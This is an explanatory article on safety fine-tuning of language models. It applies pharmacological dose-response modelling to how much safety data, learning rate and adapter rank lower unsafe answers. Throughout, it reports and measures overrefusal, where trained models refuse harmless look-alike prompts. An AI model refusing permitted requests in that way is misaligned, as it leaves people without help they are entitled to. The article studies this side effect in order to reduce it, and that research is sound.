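# Dose-response curves for safety fine-tuning: how data, learning rate and adapter rank trade refusals against overrefusal and lost capability

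## Safety fine-tuning and its side effects

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, usually refusals. A model trained to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones, so developers train it to decline them. This training changes the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) that the model uses for everything else, and side effects are common. The model may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call overrefusal. It may also get worse at mathematics, science or programming, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues named the safety tax (*Safety Tax*, 2025).

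The size of these effects depends on the number of safety examples, the number of passes over them, the learning rate and the adapter rank, which limits how the weights can change. Developers can treat these amounts as doses, as in pharmacology, and ask what dose produces half of the wanted effect and how much further they can increase it before the harm becomes serious.

### How a model learns to refuse

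The usual method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects examples that each pair a request with the answer the model should give. One invented example pairs the request "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away and take her jewellery?" with the answer "I can't help with a burglary. If something of yours is in her flat, ask her or the building manager to let you in."

Training then makes the desired answer more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the general objective of fine-tuning as the search for weights that maximize

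Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, y is the answer and yₜ is the t-th token of that answer, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The outer sum runs over all examples and the inner one over the tokens of each answer. If every example is a harmful request with a refusal, the sum contains no term for harmless requests at all. The model's behaviour on those still shifts, because the weights are shared, but nothing in the objective holds it in place. Developers can add such a term by putting harmless requests with helpful answers into the data.

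Experiments have either mixed safety examples into ordinary instruction training or trained finished models on safety data alone. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used the first method, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general-purpose instructions. Each example paired a red-teaming question, written by people to provoke a harmful answer, with a safe response generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. Huang and colleagues used the second method on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One of their two datasets, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. The other is a sample of SafeChain, an existing dataset with long chains of thought.

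Large laboratories do more than supervised fine-tuning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI follows it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward score steers it towards the better ones. Refusal training teaches the model either to comply fully or to decline, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The paper's newer method, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a general but harmless answer to a borderline question can score higher than a bare refusal. Most published experiments that vary the amount of safety training use supervised fine-tuning on open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (individual weights), so conclusions about doses apply to that setting first.

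### The settings that make up a dose

An example is one request with its answer. The computer processes examples in small groups called batches and adjusts the weights once after each batch. Each adjustment is a step. An epoch is one pass over the training data. With 1,000 examples in batches of ten, one epoch takes 100 steps and five epochs take 500.

Training on "1,000 safety examples" can describe quite different treatments. Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples with ordinary instructions, which filled most of every batch, and trained for up to four epochs with batches of 128. By our arithmetic, going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples lengthened their full training run only from about 628 steps to about 688, so the change was mostly in the share of safety material. (They kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss, so the models they tested may have stopped earlier.) Huang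 and colleagues trained only on 1,000 safety examples, for five epochs. In a design like theirs, halving the data also halves the number of steps unless the experimenter adds epochs to compensate.

The learning rate sets the size of each step. In the simplest form of training,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient records, for every weight, how fast the error grows as that weight increases. Optimizers in common use, such as Adam, rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still multiplies the result. Huang and colleagues used 0.00005 and let it shrink along a cosine curve as training went on. A rate that is too low leaves the model nearly where it was, and one that is too high can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new task. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, documentation from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, calls the learning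 rate usually the most important setting in an experiment.

The number of examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate all affect exposure, meaning how far training moves the model. Two runs with the same number of examples can differ widely in exposure, and a small dataset at a high learning rate may move a model further than a large one at a low rate.

How much of the model is free to move is a further choice. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights of a language model sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

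W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, which the experimenter picks far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too and training begins from the unaltered model.

The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. At rank 1, every row of the update is a multiple of the same row. The rank r also determines the number of trainable values, which is r × (d + k) for a d by k matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 trainable values and a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, hypothesize that if refusing requires only a few directions of change,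 an adapter limited to a few directions should have less potential to damage reasoning.

The effect of rank is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. LoRA scales its update by α/r, where r is the rank. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam and suitable initial values, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Dividing by r is meant to let settings transfer between ranks, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it makes the best learning rate approximately independent of rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* instead describes a best learning rate that shifts with rank. These findings are hard to reconcile without knowing the scaling and initial values in each case. An experiment that varies rank at a fixed learning rate may therefore also vary how far that rate is from the best one. Learning rates also don't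 carry over from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which needs a rate about ten times as large according to a rule of thumb in Thinking Machines' primer.

### Three outcomes and how researchers score them

Safety fine-tuning aims to lower the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. To measure it, researchers give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and have another language model, the automatic judge, classify each answer. One common list comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions and answers across 14 categories of harm, from drug abuse to privacy violation. Annotators labelled each question and answer together as safe or unsafe, so an answer to a harmful question can count as safe without being a refusal if it defuses the risk. Ji and colleagues also trained a moderation model on these labels. Huang and colleagues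 used it to judge each model's answers to 1,000 BeaverTails questions and reported the percentage that were harmful.

Another widely used test is StrongREJECT. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced it as a set of detailed forbidden questions with checkable answers, plus an evaluator that scores how much useful information a response contains. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula for the version in which a judge follows a written rubric:

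score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. A compliant answer with ratings of 3 and 5 scores 0.75.

An average of such scores is not the same as a share of harmful answers, and readers cannot tell from the test's name alone which of them a study reports. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the 310 StrongREJECT questions but had Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety evaluation model, classify the answers as safe or harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on human ratings of harmfulness from 0 to 4 and used it to score answers, so their result is also an average. Judges can also disagree about the same answer, which is one of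 several reasons why results differ between studies.

The overrefusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests, so the tests use look-alike prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues give the example "How can I kill weeds?" *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, in ten types that include words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence inside video games. It also contains 200 unsafe contrasts, made by slightly editing the safe prompts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person. The contrasts are needed because a model that complies with everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts.

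Röttger and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An example of partial refusal is a warning that killing time at the airport is unsafe, followed by some ways to pass the time. A study's overrefusal rate depends on whether it counts partial refusals as refusals. Sample size also affects how precise the rate is. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, so each refused prompt added two percentage points to their rate.

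For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write harmful prompts and turn each into several harmless look-alikes. They kept only the look-alikes that a majority of three other models classified as safe. The dataset has 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a check. It also includes a harder subset of about 1,000 look-alikes, selected because several leading models had refused them. Cui and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases in answers to the full set, and used GPT-4 to detect them in answers to the harder subset and the toxic prompts. The refusal rate on the harder subset is useful for comparing models or training runs, but it greatly overstates how often users would be refused when asking everyday questions.

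Researchers measure lost capability by running standard benchmarks before and after safety fine-tuning and comparing the scores. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong school students. Its 2024 edition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search helps little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts answer 65% of them correctly, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access answer 34% correctly. Many studies use only GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions. Guessing yields 25%, so a model that falls from 50% to 37.5% has lost half of its margin over chance. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), tests broader knowledge with multiple-choice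 questions in 57 subjects.

Models often answer with some randomness, and a single run on 30 problems is noisy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore sampled eight answers to each question and averaged the fraction correct over all questions, a measure they call Pass@1.

### Doses, wanted effects and toxicity

In pharmacology, a dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the amount of drug. Farinde, in *Dose-Response Relationships*, names three features that vary between such curves: potency (the curve's position along the dose axis), maximal efficacy (the greatest effect any dose attains) and slope. All three also apply to safety fine-tuning. A safety dataset is potent if a few dozen examples already lower the unsafe rate, and it has high efficacy if enough of it brings the rate close to zero. A dataset can have one property without the other. The Emax curve, a formula with a baseline,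 a ceiling and a half-effect dose, quantifies both.

Toxicity is the harm done by the same drug that treats the patient. In safety fine-tuning, the corresponding harms are overrefusal and the safety tax. The therapeutic window is the range of doses that "provides effective therapy and avoids serious adverse effects", according to FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*. Most drugs have a wide window. For a few, such as the blood thinner warfarin, a small change in dose can make the treatment fail or harm the patient, so doctors adjust the dose in very small increments. The therapeutic index expresses the gap between toxic and effective doses as a ratio.

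Safety fine-tuning is comparable to a drug because it is one intervention with several effects. Nobody can apply the part of a weight update that makes a model refuse harmful requests without the part that makes it refuse harmless ones. Both effects depend on the amount of fine-tuning, and each can have its own curve. Pharmacologists already study similar cases. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* considers a form of cell death that is therapeutic in a tumour and toxic in healthy tissue, gives each effect a separate saturating curve, and compares the exposures at which the two set in. Exposure matters there for the same reason as in training. Farinde notes that a drug's effect is controlled by its concentration at the site of action, which has no simple relation to the dose.

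Other research on language models also uses dose-response terms. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses "dose" for the strength of a signal injected into a model as it runs, and selects the strongest dose that shifts the content in the intended direction while the text stays coherent. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) estimates how many tokens of inserted text it takes to change the course of a model running on its own output in half of the trials. For a stricter outcome, whose curve rose and then fell, it does not report a clean ED50 (the half-effect dose). Studies of safety fine-tuning should likewise avoid reporting a clean ED50 where a curve changes direction.

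The parallel with drug trials has limits. In a drug trial, 50% commonly means half of the patients, whereas here it means half of the prompts on a particular list, put to one model. A different list can give a different number for the same model. Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo (2015), in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, point out that what counts as a therapeutic or toxic effect depends heavily on the type of effect considered. Similarly, a training run may be well within the acceptable range for overrefusal but already outside it for lost mathematical ability. Developers can also change the composition of the training data as well as the amount, for instance by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

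We use the pharmacological analogy only to organize scattered experiments, and we do not claim that models and bodies share a mechanism. No published work appears to fit Emax curves or compute therapeutic indices for safety fine-tuning. We calculated every such fit, ratio and index below from published tables, and we label each as ours and state its assumptions.

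## The Emax curve and how to fit it

The Emax model describes an effect that grows with dose and then levels off:

E(D) = E0 + Emax · D^h / (ED50^h + D^h)

Here D is the dose and E(D) is the average response to it. Schürmeyer, Schorning and Rahnenführer (2023), in *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves*, use this equation for the response of genes to a toxic compound. Its four parameters carry over to safety fine-tuning:

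- E0 is the response at dose zero. For safety fine-tuning, this is the unsafe rate before the model has seen any safety examples.
- Emax is the largest change that any dose can cause. It is negative for an unsafe rate, because the training lowers it. E0 + Emax is then the floor that the rate approaches as the dose grows.
- ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change.
- h, the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the response changes around ED50.

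A hypothetical model gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests before safety fine-tuning, and its curve has Emax = −36 percentage points, ED50 = 250 examples and h = 1. The curve puts the unsafe rate at 24% after 200 examples, 22% after 250 and 8% after 2,000, with a floor of 4%.

The equation has a physical basis in pharmacology. A drug acts by binding to receptors, and because the body has a limited number of them, the effect stops growing once they are all occupied. *Drug Combinations* derives the h = 1 curve for binding from this argument and presents the version with a free h as an empirical extension. Language models have no receptors, so the case for using the curve on them rests on its shape. An unsafe rate can't fall below zero, so the benefit of more safety data must eventually level off.

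According to *Seer* (2026), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes in 1919 on data from people learning to type, and concluded that a hyperbola fitted best. The Emax curve with h = 1 is part of a hyperbola. In machine learning the usual alternative is a power law with an offset, error = c + a·n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews studies that often found a good fit with this form. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, also tries MMF4, the four-parameter Emax curve in different notation. MMF4 could fit S-shaped learning curves but, like any Emax curve, could not fit curves that changed direction.

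### Effective doses and steepness

To find the dose for any other share of the effect, write p for the fraction of Emax that a dose D achieves:

p = D^h / (ED50^h + D^h)

Multiplying out gives p · ED50^h = (1 − p) · D^h, and solving for D gives

ED_p = ED50 · (p / (1 − p))^(1/h)

For p = 0.9 the ratio p/(1 − p) is 9, and for p = 0.1 it is 1/9. Going from 10% to 90% of the effect therefore requires multiplying the dose by 81^(1/h), which is 81 for h = 1, 9 for h = 2 and about 3.6 for h = 3.4.

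These differences affect which dataset sizes are worth testing. If ED50 is 240 examples and h is 1, the effect rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum between about 27 and 2,160 examples, so doubling a dataset of 500 still increases it. If h is 3.4, the same rise occurs between about 126 and 458 examples, and a sweep that starts at 600 misses nearly all of it.

### Potency and efficacy

In the Emax equation, ED50 measures a treatment's potency and Emax its efficacy. Confusing the two is a known problem in drug development. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* criticizes laboratories for optimizing potency because they assume the most potent drug is the best one.

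Two invented safety datasets show how the same mistake could happen in fine-tuning. The model starts with an unsafe rate of 40%, and h is 1 for both datasets. Dataset A has an ED50 of 50 examples and a floor of 10%, while dataset B has an ED50 of 300 and a floor of 1%. After 100 examples, the unsafe rate is 20% with A and about 30% with B. The curves cross near 780 examples, and at 2,000 the rates are about 11% for A and 6% for B. A is therefore the better choice for training on 100 examples, and B for 2,000.

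The choice of test dose can also hide a difference. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal activity to make it refuse more. At high strength, different vectors produced nearly identical rates of refusal and overrefusal. At moderate strength the rates differed, because some vectors saturated at much lower strengths than others. Although steering differs from fine-tuning, comparing safety datasets at a single large dose can miss differences in the same way.

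The ED50 defined above is a relative dose, the one that produces half of the treatment's maximum effect. Half of the effect is an unsafe rate of 25% for dataset A and 20.5% for B. An absolute effective dose is the one that brings the response to a fixed level. If the target is an unsafe rate of 10%, B needs 1,000 examples and A never reaches it, although A's ED50 is six times lower. In *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015) consider absolute doses usually more relevant for yes/no outcomes. A developer who has to meet a safety requirement will want the absolute dose, while a relative ED50 is more useful for describing where on the dose axis a treatment starts to work.

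### Fitting the curve to yes/no outcomes

Each test request gives a yes/no outcome, because the model either produces a harmful answer or does not. Suppose that a model trained at dose Dᵢ gives kᵢ harmful answers to nᵢ requests. If πᵢ = E(Dᵢ) is the unsafe rate that the curve predicts at that dose, the binomial log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

log L = Σᵢ [kᵢ log πᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) log(1 − πᵢ)]

Fitting means searching for the parameter values that maximize this sum, which are called the maximum likelihood estimate. Ordinary least squares, the usual method for continuous measurements, treats all rates as equally precise. The binomial likelihood gives more weight to a rate near zero than to one near 50%, because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

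Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation*, place the Emax curve on the log-odds instead:

log(π / (1 − π)) = E0 + Emax · D / (ED50 + D)

This form keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, but it changes the meaning of ED50. If an unsafe rate falls from 50% to a floor of 0.6%, the halfway point is 25.3% when measured on the rate but about 7.2% when measured on log-odds, by our calculation. At 7.2%, 87% of the fall in the rate has already happened. Two analysts could therefore report very different ED50s from the same experiment. All our fits use the rate itself.

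The search sometimes has no solution. In *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*, Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens for three doses with h = 1. They assume normally distributed errors and a response that rises with dose, so for an unsafe rate the response is the reduction from baseline.

Return to the invented model with unsafe rates of 40%, 24% and 8% at 0, 200 and 2,000 examples. The reductions are 0, 16 and 32 points. The average slope up to the middle dose is 16/200 = 0.08 points per example, and up to the top dose it is 32/2,000 = 0.016. The formula from Aletti and colleagues then gives

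ED50 = (32 − 16) / (0.08 − 0.016) = 250

The formula works only if the points rise and bend downwards. If the middle dose had scored 7%, better than the top dose, the points would no longer rise. The best-fitting curve would jump straight from baseline to plateau, with ED50 shrinking towards zero. If the middle dose had scored 37%, its point would lie below a straight line from the first point to the last. The best fit would then be a straight line, which an Emax curve can approach only as ED50 goes to infinity. In either case, no finite, positive ED50 maximizes the likelihood, so changing the software won't help.

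Even when the fit doesn't fail outright, its estimates can be very unstable. In the same example, a middle rate of 21% instead of 24% would give an ED50 of about 165, and a rate of 27% would give about 390. With 200 test prompts, the standard error of the middle rate is about three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues describe two more problems with fitting yes/no data. If a dose produces no harmful answers, the fitted log-odds can diverge to minus infinity, which is called separation. If the curve is nearly flat over the tested doses, the data contain little information about its parameters and the search may not converge. They prefer to penalize the likelihood using the Jeffreys prior, which gave more stable estimates in their simulations. Aletti and colleagues tested a related correction. It almost always produced an estimate when the points bent the wrong way, but almost never when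 the response had stopped rising by the middle dose. In the latter case, they recommend collecting more data at a lower dose.

### When three parameters are enough

Estimating h along with the other three parameters requires more doses and more precise rates. Zhang and colleagues cite meta-analyses of drug studies in which the simpler curve with h = 1 fitted most datasets about as well as the full one. Setting h = 1 is a reasonable starting point for safety fine-tuning too, though nobody seems to have collected enough fine-tuning curves to check whether the simpler curve fits them as well.

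A "three-parameter" fit can also be one that estimates the Hill coefficient, as in *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children*, a clinical trial with a yes/no outcome and four doses. The estimated coefficient was 2.22, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 3.96, which barely excludes an ordinary hyperbola (a Hill coefficient of 1). This uncertainty also makes the dose for 95% of the effect very uncertain. The estimate was 0.242 micrograms per kilogram, with an interval from 0.114 to 1.948, while the highest dose tested was 0.1.

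When the data can't determine a parameter, analysts may fix it in advance, as long as they report how much the result depends on the chosen value. *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics* had four concentrations of an HIV drug and could not reliably estimate the half-effect concentration, the maximum effect and the Hill coefficient together. It therefore fixed the half-effect concentration at 15 micromolar as a working value and repeated the fit with 10 and 25.

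### A sweep that starts near the plateau

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of safety data in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They argue that the usual safety datasets, with 20,000 to more than 300,000 examples, are costly to train on and often cause overrefusal. Their own dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests with safe answers and half harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. To decide how many safety examples to include, they first trained on safety examples alone, at seven sizes from 600 to 1,800.

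The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first taught to follow general instructions but not to refuse. They used full fine-tuning with two epochs, batches of eight and a learning rate of 0.000001. We calculate that the runs lasted 150 to 450 steps, so runs with more examples also trained for longer.

They measured the unsafe rate on 2,000 held-out prompts from the dataset that supplied the training examples, using a safety classifier as judge. A test so close to the training data probably makes the model look safer than it is. They measured overrefusal on 500 harmless prompts that language models had rewritten to look more dangerous. The table gives the published rates and the counts we derived from them.

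| Safety examples | Unsafe rate | Harmful answers out of 2,000 | Overrefusal rate | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 55 | 11.4% | 57 |
| 800 | 1.85% | 37 | 11.4% | 57 |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 20 | 13.0% | 65 |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 17 | 12.0% | 60 |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 16 | 12.2% | 61 |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.4% | 62 |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 14 | 12.2% | 61 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has essentially converged beyond 1,000 examples, and the counts support this. Between 600 and 1,000 examples, the number of harmful answers falls by 35, about four times the standard error of the difference. Between 1,000 and 1,800, it falls by six, with a standard error of 5.8. If the two counts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to +0.9 percentage points.

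The counts are not quite independent because every model answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive. In the most favourable case, the larger dataset fixed six of the 20 failures and caused no new ones, and an exact test would give a p-value of 0.03. We can't tell from the published totals whether that happened. They also include only one result per dose, so we can't estimate how much the rate would vary between repeated training runs.

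Overrefusal shows no trend. The lowest and highest counts differ by eight refusals, less than the standard error of about ten. Without a test of the model before safety fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of the 11 to 13% comes from the safety data. Safety examples may have raised overrefusal sharply at doses below the smallest one tested, or the model may have started near this level.

The missing baseline causes an equally serious problem for ED50. When D is far above ED50, the Emax curve for an unsafe rate is approximately

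E(D) ≈ floor + (E0 − floor) · ED50^h / D^h

This is a power law with an offset. E0 and ED50 appear only inside the product (E0 − floor) · ED50^h, so a higher starting rate with a lower ED50 gives almost the same curve over the tested doses. More test prompts at those doses would barely help to estimate E0 and ED50 separately.

To see how much this matters, assume a floor of 0.6%, just below the lowest rate in the sweep, and rearrange the Emax equation:

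(E0 − E(D)) / (E(D) − floor) = (D / ED50)^h

With an assumed starting rate of 20%, the left side is 17.25/2.15 = 8.0 at 600 examples and 19.0/0.40 = 47.5 at 1,000. These values give h = 3.5 and an ED50 of about 330 examples. With a starting rate of 50%, the values are 22.0 and 122.5, which give h = 3.4 and an ED50 of about 240 examples.

We also fitted all seven doses by binomial maximum likelihood. The last column below gives the deviance, a measure of misfit. At the usual 5% level, we would reject a curve if its deviance were above about 11 in the first two rows or about 12.6 in the last two.

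| Assumed starting rate | Assumed floor | h | ED50 (our fit) | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 3.1 (fitted) | about 310 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.9 (fitted) | about 210 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 (assumed) | about 70 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 1 (assumed) | about 27 | 7.5 |

The steep curves fit better, but we chose their floor after seeing the data, and the hyperbolas fit well enough that we can't reject them. The half-effect dose could therefore be 27 examples or 310, depending on assumptions that the sweep can't test. Even if a starting rate of 20% and a floor of 0.6% were exactly right, sampling error would leave a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 430 examples.

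All four estimates lie below the smallest dose in the sweep. On the two steep curves, 600 examples already give about 89% and 96% of the possible reduction. Li and colleagues ran the sweep to find how much data was enough, and locating the plateau served that purpose. They chose 1,200 safety examples, which they then mixed with look-alikes. Estimating ED50, however, requires doses on the slope and a dose of zero.

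### Choosing better doses

Statisticians have worked out which doses are most informative. A D-optimal design is the set of doses, with a share of the observations for each, that makes the joint uncertainty about all the parameters as small as possible. For the hyperbolic model on a range from 0 to b, Aletti and colleagues give three doses with a third of the observations at each. Two are the ends of the range, and the middle one is

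D_mid = b · ED50 / (b + 2 · ED50)

For a range of 0 to 2,000 examples and an ED50 of 250, the middle dose is 2,000 × 250 / 2,500 = 200, so the design uses 0, 200 and 2,000 examples. The expected response at the middle dose is exactly halfway between the responses at the two ends, which helps keep the three measured points in the right order.

The formula requires ED50, which the experiment is meant to find, so the experimenter has to guess it. The best middle dose would be about 26 examples if ED50 were 27, and about 237 if it were 310. Aletti and colleagues simulated experiments with six responses per dose. An estimate existed in 97.5% of them when the guess was right, but in only 84.5% when the guess was a quarter of the true value.

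The usual solution is to experiment in two stages. *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models* (Flournoy, May and Tommasi, 2018) studies a procedure in which a small first stage gives a rough estimate of the ED50, the second stage uses the best doses for that estimate, and the final fit uses all the data. The procedure did better than a fixed design in some simulated scenarios. For a model like the one Li and colleagues trained, we would start with 0, 25, 75, 250 and 2,000 safety examples, which covers the range of ED50s in the table above. The small runs would be short, since 75 examples take about 19 steps with the same batch size and number of epochs.

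Three doses are also the minimum. A hyperbola with three parameters passes exactly through any three suitably ordered points, so the fit looks perfect whether or not the model is right. Schürmeyer and colleagues note that the D-optimal design for the full model, with h unknown, has four equally weighted doses: zero, the maximum and two in between that depend on ED50 and h. In their gene experiments, equally spaced doses did well and logarithmically spaced ones did poorly, but that ranking depends on the ED50s of those genes. With an ED50 of 250 and a maximum dose of 2,000, equal spacing would put most doses on the flat part of the curve.

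These designs assume normal errors of the same size at every dose, but the error in an unsafe rate depends on the rate itself. With 2,000 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 0.19 for a rate of 0.7%. The best design for a yes/no outcome will therefore differ somewhat from an equal split of runs among doses of 0, 200 and 2,000. Extra prompts also can't replace extra training runs, because all the answers from one model are affected by the same random variation in its training. With seven runs, an experimenter would learn more about ED50 from two each at 0, 200 and 2,000, plus one at 600 to check the curve's shape, than from one run at each of seven doses between 600 and 1,800.

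## The amount of safety data

Researchers usually report the dose of safety data as a number of examples, but the amount of safety training a model receives also depends on the share of safety examples in the training mix, the length of the answers and the number of training steps. These often change along with the number of examples.

### Units of dose

Changing the number of safety examples also changes their share of the training data, the total amount of data, or both. Bianchi and colleagues mixed safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so it was mainly the share that changed. By our calculation, it rose from 0.5% at 100 examples to 4.8% at 1,000 and 9.1% at 2,000. *SafeCoT* (2025), which tested a model that reads both images and text, cut the number of unsafe training samples from 2,030 to 100 and paired every subset with an equal number of general queries, so the share stayed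 at one half while the total shrank. When developers train on safety data alone, the share is 100% at every dose and the number of training steps grows with the amount of data.

One thousand safety examples made up 4.8% of Bianchi and colleagues' training mix, but only about 0.1% of the mix in a sweep Meta ran for its Llama 2 chat models the same year, which also included some 900,000 helpfulness samples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) says that making refusal pairs about 5% of the training data is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. That share would be about 1,050 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' mix and about 47,000 in Meta's. The rule is also rough because the paper cites Bianchi and colleagues, whose main curves show average harmfulness scores rather than percentages of prompts.

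The share of safety data can also differ between tokens and examples, because a long answer weighs more in the training objective than a short one. Suppose a developer mixes 1,000 refusals of 50 tokens with 20,000 ordinary answers of 200 tokens. The refusals are 4.8% of the examples but only 1.2% of the tokens. If each refusal also included 600 tokens of reasoning, the refusals would be about 14% of the tokens. DirectRefusal and SafeChain, the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, differ in this way.

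The number of training steps is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. If a model trained on more data is safer, the cause may be the content of the extra examples or simply the longer training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control run with the same amount of computation raised those refusals by at most ten percentage points, so the content of the data, rather than the number of steps, caused most of the overrefusal in that experiment.

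Even when the data come from the same source, the number of examples needed can depend on how they are selected. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) compared ways of selecting a subset of 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a large public safety dataset. Its own method needed 700 examples to reach safety comparable to the full set, while selection by a language-model judge needed 5,616 and keyword rules needed 21,566. The wording of the requests also affects the result. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions. An ED50 measured in examples therefore applies only to the dataset and training recipe used to measure it.

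### The sweeps of 2023

Bianchi and colleagues tested six doses of safety data, from 100 to 2,000 examples, plus a model with none. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA at rank 4 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and found similar patterns in all three. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Average harmfulness began to fall at 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

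Overrefusal kept growing beyond that point. With 2,000 safety examples, more than half of the model's answers to the 50 harmless XSTest prompts showed what Bianchi and colleagues call exaggerated safety. The exact level is uncertain, because a measured rate of 50% on so few prompts has a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64%, but the rise with dose is clear. In a blind comparison on these prompts, the annotators often preferred the answers of the model trained without safety data. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few examples resembling the XSTest prompts. Li and colleagues cite this work for the claim that more than 2,000 examples increase overrefusal, but 2,000 was the largest dose tested, and overrefusal had already increased at smaller doses.

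LLaMA 7B's capability scores hardly changed across all doses, ranging from 76.9% to 77.3% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 34.2% to 35.2% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 79.3% to 79.8% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). For these tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the given options instead of having it write an answer, so the scores can't show a new habit of refusing or a loss of skill in long chains of reasoning.

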